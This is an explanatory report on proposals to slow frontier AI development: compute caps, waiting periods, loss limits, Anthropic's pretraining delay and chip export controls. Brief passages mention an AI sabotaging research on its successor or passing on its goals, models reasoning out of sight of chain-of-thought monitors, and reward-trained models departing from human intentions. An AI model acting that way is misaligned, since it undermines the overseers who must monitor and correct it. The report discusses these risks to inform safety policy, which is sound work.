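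Leicht's main objection is that limits on inputs seem fairly easy to game. For example, a company could have a customer generate training data on the compute set aside for customers, then buy that data. Lifland and colleagues would bar companies under the rule from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on customer data. They note that even under a rule that sent all compute to customers, companies could stockpile data beforehand, and their staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

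A more basic criticism, which Lifland and colleagues made of their own August proposal, is that a constant percentage cap provides most of its extra time too early. They would rather have the time late in an intelligence explosion, when the risk is greatest and more capable AI systems could help with safety research. A waiting period for new models adds more time at that stage. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a forum post by elifland and romeo (2026), rates share caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better, and recommends ideally combining the two, as California's proposed SB 27 does. The post responds to Evan Hubinger, who would rather block companies from using new models internally than reallocate their compute.

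Amodei also prefers other tools, namely waiting periods and a power to block models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A 15% cap looks like the much stronger measure, although Dean and Larsen's estimate uses a slightly different milestone.

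*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to examine whether safety work should take any of its compute from capability research. Taking the compute from customers instead leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but AI systems also spend longer at each dangerous level, and customers wait longer for better models. If development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers that chance to 51% in Gan's baseline. This is within one percentage point of the result from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research.

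If that is right, Dean and Larsen's illustration is wrong to give most of the freed compute to customers. However, Gan's regulator works under a limit on how much service customers may lose and a deadline for every capability milestone. The result may not hold for a regulator willing to accept a delay of several years.

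## What does a waiting period before new models join the research do?

A waiting period delays a company's use of its newest model in capability research, which continues with people and older models. It doesn't limit the chips available for that research, unlike a share cap, which lets the company use its newest model immediately. The delay slows a feedback loop. Researchers use each new model to write code, run experiments and interpret results, and the experiments yield better methods and training data for the next model, which then does the same work faster. If METR is right that AI causes about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, this loop already has a large effect on the speed of research there.

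Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. This speed limit is one of his five principles for legislation. He wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He doesn't object to milder uses, such as having a model write code that filters training data, which AI companies have done for years, and he intends the wait to separate the two. He compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

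Anthropic has also voluntarily committed to a shorter waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable.

### Which models and which uses

Under a waiting period, the models researchers may use keep improving but stay a fixed time behind the newest one. A freeze instead sets a capability level, such as a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and bars every model above it from capability research. The gap between the newest model and the best permitted one grows throughout the freeze. Lifland and colleagues think a single country could hold such a level constant only if it was fairly high, presumably because foreign competitors would otherwise catch up.

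A waiting period can apply to the developer alone or to its customers as well. An internal-only rule lets the company sell a new model immediately, so the public may get it before the company's own researchers do. Lifland and colleagues count this as an advantage, because society gets more time to respond to each model before it speeds up work on the next one. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, worry that customers such as start-ups could use a new model for AI research without any wait and that the results would reach its developer. A rule that also binds customers would prevent this, but the developer would lose revenue and everyone else would get access later.

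The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes instead that a company be required to release a model publicly before using it for its own AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, understands the aim but fears the incentives would be too perverse. For example, a company eager to use a model in research would have a reason to release it before finishing its safety tests.

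Deciding when the wait begins is hard because developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, while they train it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives the most detailed design. The wait begins when the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights. Until the wait ends, the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would last 10 days at first and might rise to 90, since some problems, such as those that appear only when many agents work together, take longer to find.

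A company could get around a rule that covers only "significantly" better models by making a series of improvements that are each too small to count. Annawang's design compares each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so small improvements add up. The design allows the company to keep training a checkpoint during its wait. Annawang considered forbidding this, but thought that developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing and that untried methods would pile up in the meantime.

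### How the delay builds up

Suppose, only for illustration, that AI multiplies the speed of research and that this multiplier doubles every T days. A company that must use models D days old gets the multiplier from D days ago, which is smaller by a factor of 2^(D/T). If T is six months, a 14-day wait lowers the speed of research by about 5% and a 90-day wait lowers it by about 29%. If T is one month, a 90-day wait lowers it to just over an eighth.

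Those reductions apply when the rule begins. Slower research then delays the next models, so the newest model is no longer as far ahead of the one that researchers may use. If every unit of research adds the same amount to the speed-up, the speed-up eventually grows at a rate r that satisfies

r = g · e^(−rD)

where g is its growth rate without the rule. With a 90-day wait, a doubling time of six months becomes 7.8 months, and a doubling time of one month becomes 2.4 months.

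The table shows how much longer it takes to train a model that would speed up research ten times as much as today's best.

| | Speed-up doubles every six months | Speed-up doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed without a rule | 20 months | 3.3 months |
| Delay from a 14-day wait | 31 days | 29 days |
| Delay from a 90-day wait | 6.1 months | 5.3 months |
| Delay from a freeze at today's level | 58 months | 10 months |

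A fixed wait therefore slows research most, in proportion, when progress is fastest. The 90-day wait makes the slower climb about 30% longer and the faster one about 160% longer. It does not gain more days in the faster case, however. For short waits, the delay is roughly

delay = D · ln S

where S is the factor by which the speed-up grows before the milestone. For a tenfold rise, this comes to 2.3 times the length of the wait, whether the rise takes months or years.

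The example leaves out growth in compute and assumes that research speed depends entirely on AI, but a company can fall back on its human researchers. A 90-day wait could therefore lower research speed eightfold only if AI had already raised it at least eightfold. Cotra inferred a much smaller speed-up in methods for 2026, of two to three times. In the near future, the effect would probably be closer to the slower case.

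### Whether 14 days is enough

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that the 14-day commitment is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. He calls even this calculation optimistic, because the real number of generations may be far lower and the calculation assumes no progress during the waits.

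Simulations that allow for such progress give a much shorter delay. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Both delays are two to three times as long as the wait, much as in the simple example.

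Lifland estimates the delay to two earlier milestones. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day rule throughout an intelligence explosion, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later than it otherwise would, and would be able to automate nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the second milestone by about 3.5 to 5 months. The second milestone is delayed more than the first because AI contributes more to research by then. These are medians of wide distributions, and the estimate for the longer wait assumes that the rule covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. His figures also come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with Gould and Bostock's is not independent confirmation.

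Amodei describes the 14-day wait as an experiment and a "first small step". Lifland wants a much longer wait but calls the commitment "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique. That practice is probably the best argument for the commitment. A company that tries the rule has to decide which models it covers and which tasks count as capability research, and it can find mistakes in those decisions while their consequences are still small.

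The commitment would gain much less time than Amodei wanted, though. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hoped for in September. Häggström also objects to Anthropic making the longer wait conditional on its competitors doing the same. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, unconditionally. The disagreement is partly about what a unilateral delay would achieve, since a competitor that did not wait could take the lead.

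In the slower version of the example, a wait of a little over six months causes a delay of one year. The nine-month wait that Lifland and colleagues suggested in August would cause a delay of about 17 months. Amodei suggests starting with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which is shorter than both, but under his proposal the agency could extend it to such lengths.

### Waiting periods compared with share caps

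Dean and Larsen expect a 15% share cap to delay progress by a year, roughly three times the delay that Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait. The cap also slows progress earlier, whereas a waiting period has little effect until newer models are much better at research than the ones they replace. In simulations by Lifland and colleagues, a nine-month wait allowed faster progress at low capability levels than minimum shares of compute for other uses did, but slower progress at high levels.

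Lifland and Romeo Dean (posting as elifland and romeo) would combine the compute cap with the waiting period to get the cap's immediate slowdown and the waiting period's long-term and structural benefits. Between the two, they slightly prefer the cap, but they would choose whichever rule was much more politically feasible. They think they may well change their minds.

Some benefits of a waiting period have little to do with speed. An AI system that does research on its successor might sabotage the work or train the successor to share its own goals. Lifland and colleagues argue that keeping the newest models out of research delays the point when AI can do this. A share cap protects less against this because the company may still use its most capable model for whatever research the cap allows.

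People who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development may also find a waiting period easier to accept than a share cap. They think the newest model adds little to research, so they should expect the wait to slow research only slightly. A share cap would take away most of a company's research compute whether or not they are right.

Evan Hubinger, the AI safety researcher who would rather restrict internal use, argues mainly for a system in which a company may not deploy a model internally if a risk assessment finds the risk too high. Lifland and Dean instead compare the rules without assessments of each model's risk. Both sides want to slow AI development and see a company's internal use of its own models as a suitable place to intervene. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to depend on how far one can trust risk assessments.

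If assessors can reliably tell which models are dangerous, Hubinger's approach has a clear advantage over a fixed wait, because it can hold back a dangerous model for as long as necessary and let a safe one through quickly. A 60-day rule delays both equally, and may let a model join the research on day 61 even if it is still dangerous. Lifland doubts that the science of assessing models is ready. He supports giving the government power to block internal deployment, but expects contested judgement calls that are unavoidable for now. A fixed number of days, like a fixed percentage of compute, doesn't require anyone to judge a model's risk.

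A waiting period requires an auditor to look at what a new model is doing and decide whether it amounts to capability research. Lifland and colleagues think this is feasible after some trial and error. They would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them. Lifland thinks a waiting period also needs the same verified records of compute use as a share cap, because a company could otherwise run the new model on unmonitored chips.

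A waiting period also depends on limiting developers to older models that are clearly worse than new ones, so an exemption for small models can undermine it. California's proposed SB 27 exempts models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Lifland and colleagues think methods probably already improve fast enough for a new model below that line to beat the larger, months-old models the rule would permit. Developers could then do their research with a series of small new models, without waiting.

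## What happens to research when training runs are paused or capped by capability?

A pause on training runs stops a company from making a model, whereas a waiting period lets it train any model but restricts how its researchers use it. During a pause, researchers can still test methods on small models, improve training data and write better software. They can also run experiments on the chips that the final run would have needed. Final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so a pause would have given its researchers about 11% more compute for experiments. If λ is 0.79, as in the earlier examples, that would have sped up the discovery of methods by roughly 8%.

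A capability cap leaves research free in the same way but has no fixed end. It forbids models above a certain capability level until developers meet a condition. The blocking power that Amodei wants is a cap of this kind, and it would cover training as well as deployment, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

### What builds up during a limit

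An overhang is a stock of unused compute, methods or models that builds up under a restriction and allows fast progress once the restriction ends. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, a 2026 paper for the AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover argue that almost every way of slowing AI creates one. Under a share cap, the stock is compute that the company could move from customers back to research. Under a waiting period, it is finished models that researchers may not yet use. Under a limit on training runs, it is methods that nobody has used in a large model.

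Suppose a company trains a new flagship model every six months. Each year its training compute grows 4.3-fold and its methods improve threefold, so each model has 3.6 times the effective compute of the one before. A six-month pause removes one model from the series, and the next arrives on its original date with 13 times the effective compute of the last model before the pause. Capability falls up to six months behind during the pause, then returns to the old trend in a single jump.

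That is an extreme case, because it assumes that the pause does not slow research at all. In practice, the missing model would have helped with the research, and its sales would have paid for chips. Researchers also could not check which of their new methods still work at full scale, so some of the stock of methods would turn out to be worthless. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives another reason to expect a smaller stock. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards new algorithms largely as discoveries made while scaling up, and he observes that progress in them tends to correlate with access to compute. But a pause on final runs leaves a company all its chips, so this correlation is a stronger argument for compute caps than for pauses.

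### When the delay is worth having

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking developers to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, though not to stop AI research in general. No leading developer paused. The overhang objection was prominent in the debate over the letter. Critics argued that chips and methods would keep improving during a pause, so developers would then make one large jump, and society would have less time to adapt than if the same progress came in small steps.

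Larsen and colleagues answer that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress later does more damage than the extra time does good. This condition can be written as

D · v₁ > C · v₂

D is the number of months gained while the limit is in force, and C is the number of months lost again during the catch-up. v₁ and v₂ measure how useful a month is for safety work and preparation in each period. If the company catches up completely, C equals D and the limit only moves time from later to earlier, so it is worth having only if a month with today's models is more useful than a month with stronger ones. If the company makes up half the lost time, the limit is worth having unless a later month is more than twice as useful.

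In 2023, critics expected C, the jump when the limit ends, to be large. Amodei thought at the time that v₁ was small because researchers had only weak models to study, but he now puts it much higher. C is hard to estimate and depends partly on how the limit ends. Larsen and colleagues point out that there is no jump if the limit stays in place or if regulators raise it gradually.

### A limit on pretraining loss

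Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) and suggested using loss to decide where to set a capability limit on training runs. He argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text, so companies should track how well their models predict.

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The loss is the average of −ln p over a whole text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

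*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reprints the central paragraph of Pachocki's proposal for "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Under his proposal, developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, and would then agree on the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

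A limit on pretraining loss may serve a purpose besides slowing research. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could rely less and less on monitoring models' written reasoning, partly because better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write out no reasoning. The limit would restrain this ability to work without written reasoning, which such monitoring cannot detect.

A loss limit also avoids a weakness of operations caps, which become easier to satisfy as methods improve. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in a training run. An operations cap at that level would have stopped GPT-6 Astra and allowed most of the 2026 Claude models.

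Pachocki himself names four difficulties: companies are hard to compare, there is no link to practical safety tests, progress also happens outside pretraining, and the lowest achievable loss is unknown.

Companies' losses are hard to compare because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that one can compare the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves but not their heights. One reason is that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token, as Davidmanheim points out. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one cuts it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, a loss of 1.0 for the first corresponds to 0.8 for the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, and several OpenAI researchers replied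 that this adjustment isn't hard. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for testing every company's models.

A regulator also can't tell from a loss figure whether a model can, for example, hack a bank. Nor does anyone know how much of the loss is unavoidable, and therefore how much further it can fall. Larsen and colleagues would slow AI down now despite these two problems, which they think affect only the choice of when to apply a limit. They take progress outside pretraining more seriously, as does Anthropic.

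### What a loss limit would miss

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most important is that loss does not register what reinforcement learning adds after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives these figures, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

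| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher on capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The effect is smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

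In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws aimed at the scale of pretraining would fail to keep up as companies turned to reasoning methods. Epoch AI later found that reasoning models made a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch cannot tell how much of this improvement came from reinforcement learning, because companies also began using more compute for each answer at about the same time.

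Another drawback Kaplan raises is that a company could make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises his view that this would cost almost nothing. Larsen and colleagues give an absurd example: a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick. A company that switched to predicting several tokens at once would be harder to judge, because the change may be an honest improvement but makes it unclear what the loss should measure. Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives.

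Finally, Kaplan expects a loss limit to push companies into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks and has evidence that faulty tasks contributed to some recent incidents. It worries about what models learn when training rewards them for results, which is nearly the opposite of Pachocki's concern at OpenAI about intelligence that appears without written reasoning. If both companies are right, a limit on pretraining alone would exchange one danger for the other. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

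According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that companies could use the time under a limit to find better ways of training models. The overhang would then consist of pretraining methods that companies could use as soon as the limit rose.

### How much progress would continue?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, allow a rough estimate of how much progress could continue under a loss limit. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the loss of each underlying pretrained model on text published after its training data ended, and fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from this loss and its release date. The equation fits well (R² = 0.90).

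At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (35% to 75%). Ivanov concludes that a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress if the result applies to closed models, but he is far from certain that it does.

The estimate that a limit would at most halve the speed of progress assumes that companies would improve their post-training at least as fast as before, since they would have nothing else to improve. But reinforcement learning may eventually need better pretrained models, in which case progress could fall below half speed. Larsen and colleagues consider this an open question. They find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through post-training alone, and that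 those researchers could then build still smarter systems despite the limit.

OpenAI's history suggests that the effect of a limit depends heavily on when it starts. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Apart from GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from work done after pretraining. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss would therefore have done little to slow OpenAI until late 2025. The loss fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards, so the same kind of limit would restrict far more today. The earlier lack of change could be partly a measurement artefact, because OpenAI tested on little text and changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

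Ivanov's figures can also illustrate a temporary limit. Suppose a loss limit lasts one year, and a company then needs three months to train a model with everything it has learned. The table shows the gain in index points since the limit began, depending on how much of the lost progress the company recovers.

| | No limit | Half recovered | All recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| After six months | 6.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
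| After 12 months, when the limit ends | 13.3 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| After 15 months | 16.6 | 13.4 | 16.6 |
| Yearly pace in the last three months | 13.3 | 26 | 39 |
| Delay after 15 months | none | 2.9 months | none |

When the limit ends, the company is nearly six months behind. It then progresses at two to three times the normal pace for three months, and safety researchers would have the least time to examine each new model during that period.

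Larsen and colleagues model how capability would change under several kinds of limit. They, too, expect a company that abandons a loss limit to catch up very quickly, perhaps to near its original trend. Their chart assumes a cap on general capability, and they note that Pachocki's version would create somewhat less overhang because post-training could keep improving.

They still support his proposal as it stands, provided a reasonable third party applies it. A shared standard could gain further limits later, and they think this benefit probably outweighs the risk that it crowds out better rules. They would support it much more strongly if it also limited research on pretraining methods, so that fewer unused methods built up. Such a rule would have to cover small experiments as well as large runs, so it would lose much of the simplicity that makes a loss limit attractive.

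Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, considers any limit on model capability a fundamentally bad way to pace AI, because methods keep accumulating and China could steal them, which would probably end the slowdown abruptly. He adds that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. This objection applies to Pachocki's milestones. If none is convincing, developers must either keep the limit while the overhang grows or exceed it without good evidence of safety.

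### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

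Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and related projects. AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026) adds that smaller internal research and development continues. It is unclear how, if at all, the chips intended for the training run are being used in the meantime.

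If Anthropic's training compute grows fourfold a year, in line with its spending, and its methods improve threefold a year, a run that starts six weeks later can have about a third more effective compute. The resulting model would be late, but roughly as capable as the old trend predicts for its new release date. If Anthropic instead trains the model it had originally planned, that model is six weeks behind the trend, and the newer methods aren't used until the next generation. Transferring staff may delay progress for longer than postponing the run, because it leaves less labour for discovering new methods.

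Some outsiders doubt that the pause slows Anthropic much. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining and would have spent these weeks on post-training anyway. Kaplan's curve gives this suspicion some support because it includes an unreleased internal model from November, which 机器之心 says has a much lower pretraining loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2. Anthropic therefore entered the pause with a strong new model that its remaining reinforcement learning staff could keep working on.

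## What have chip export controls done to Chinese AI research?

US controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China, in place since October 2022, are the largest real case of restricted compute. China now has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, but its best models have usually trailed the American ones by less than a year. The controls had large gaps until at least late 2026, so this record is better evidence of the effects of loose limits than of tight ones.

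### What Washington barred and allowed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export control rules. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rules as expanding "in fits and starts", with several reversals.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them | Tighter |
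| October 2023 | Controls on more chips, including Nvidia's H800 | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing of chips and some model weights | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, a weaker chip made for China; approvals resumed that summer | Tighter, then looser |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
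| December 2025 | The president announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

The decision to allow H200 sales to China was a big concession. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the H200's processing power at more than six times the H20's. The sales partly offset Chinese companies' shortage of training compute in the short term, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

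The US government has also extended the controls beyond chips. It worked with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking equipment, as American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* recounts, and in 2026 it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's best models, Fable and Mythos. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a government letter required a licence before any foreign person could receive the models, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality at short notice.

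The rule of 19 November 2026 covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A company that could not import a chip could still use one in a data centre in Malaysia or Indonesia, and BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies getting around the controls this way. According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

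This threshold restricts the training of large models much more than the testing of methods. Supplying the chip-hours that went into DeepSeek-V3 would take 760 H100s about five months, while training GPT-6 Astra would take them more than a century. That number of chips is not far below the 1,000 H100s that Barnett projects for the median new method in 2028.

Congress may soon add to the controls. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill contained three export control bills, and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. One of these, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Blackwell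 is one generation ahead of the H200, which Washington still allows into China case by case.

### The gap in compute

The United States has 72% of the AI compute acquired worldwide since 2022, according to Epoch AI estimates reported in the Taiwanese news article *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The American share was 78% in the first half of 2026, so the gap is still growing. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the compute, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes this to weaker chip models and the export rules.

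The gap between individual companies is smaller. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI.

Export controls are only part of the reason Chinese start-ups lack compute. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan named limited capital as a second reason. Denain and Wu's figures support him. OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much on research and development compute as Z.ai, and no change in export rules would have removed that difference.

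### The lag in capability

Epoch AI calculated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Chan put the lag at "several months or more" in April. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag could reach nine months. None of these figures is evidence that the lag has grown in step with the gap in compute.

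Benchmark scores suggest that China has nearly caught up, but they don't show how many months behind it is. An online dashboard, *US vs China*, cites Stanford's AI Index for a gap of 2.7 percentage points between the two countries' top models, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. The trade newspaper Digitimes describes the difference as close to the margin of error. The older figure is a range, apparently over several tests, so it may not be comparable with the newer one. Scores on any test also converge as models approach its maximum. Chan still saw a clear American lead in mathematics, programming and long tasks for AI agents.

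The formula for a one-off cut, ln k / g, gives a rough estimate of the lag a compute gap should cause. If compute triples every year on both sides, a company with 3.5 times less compute should be about 14 months behind. For the two countries as a whole, the ratio is nine to one, which gives a lag of two years. Chinese developers have done much better than that. The most likely reason is that they learned a great deal from American companies, since the formula doesn't account for learning from rivals, although they may also have used their chips more carefully.

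### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, and it became the standard example of innovation under scarcity. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia had developed this chip for China after the first controls, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). An H800 does arithmetic as fast as an H100. But it exchanges data with the other chips in its server at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900, because the 2022 rule limited the speed of these links as well as the speed of calculation.

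Slow links were a serious problem for V3 because it is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The "experts", the parts it switches on and off, are spread over many chips, which must constantly exchange data. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the engineers limited each token to experts on at most four servers. They wrote a training schedule that moves data for one part of the work while the chips calculate another, and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. They also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones.

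DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. This took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier, took about eleven times as many. V3 beat it on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported.

Scarcity explains only part of this result. Much of the saving comes from the mixture-of-experts design, which is older than the controls and which American companies also use. The limit on servers and the training schedule were much more direct responses to the H800's slow links. Part of this engineering only recovered performance that the controls had taken away, and a company with H100s would have needed less of it. 8-bit arithmetic, by contrast, saves compute on any chip that supports it.

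V3 also cost more to develop than many people assumed. The well-known figure of $5.6 million is the rental value of the 2.8 million chip-hours used in the final training run, and excludes all the earlier research and experiments.

DeepSeek has never claimed that better methods make chips unimportant. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In December 2025, the company said its V3.2 model had narrower knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computation. In a Hudson Institute report that argues for strict controls, David Feith writes that leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have also publicly described limited access to chips as their major constraint. Companies may complain about chips partly to get the controls relaxed, but a company that needs customers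 and investors has little reason to advertise a weakness it doesn't have.

### Other explanations for Chinese progress

Chinese developers had more compute than the export controls were meant to allow, partly from stockpiles. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, acquired about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the controls. Stockpiles cannot explain recent progress, though. If a company's need for compute triples every year, the chips that met all of it in 2022 would meet less than 4% of it in 2025.

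Smuggling probably matters more. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China through 2025, about a third of the country's compute. Trade records suggest that one route runs through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If China's compute triples each year, losing a third of it would set the country back a little over four months, so even stopping all smuggling would have added only modestly to the lag.

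Chinese developers also rented chips. Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026) reports that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, gave up a $150 million contract for Blackwell Ultra chips in Indonesia after the November rule. At that month's market price of $7.19 an hour for a B300, which is a Blackwell Ultra chip, the money would have paid for about 2,400 of them for a year. That is more chips than DeepSeek used to train V3, and each is much faster.

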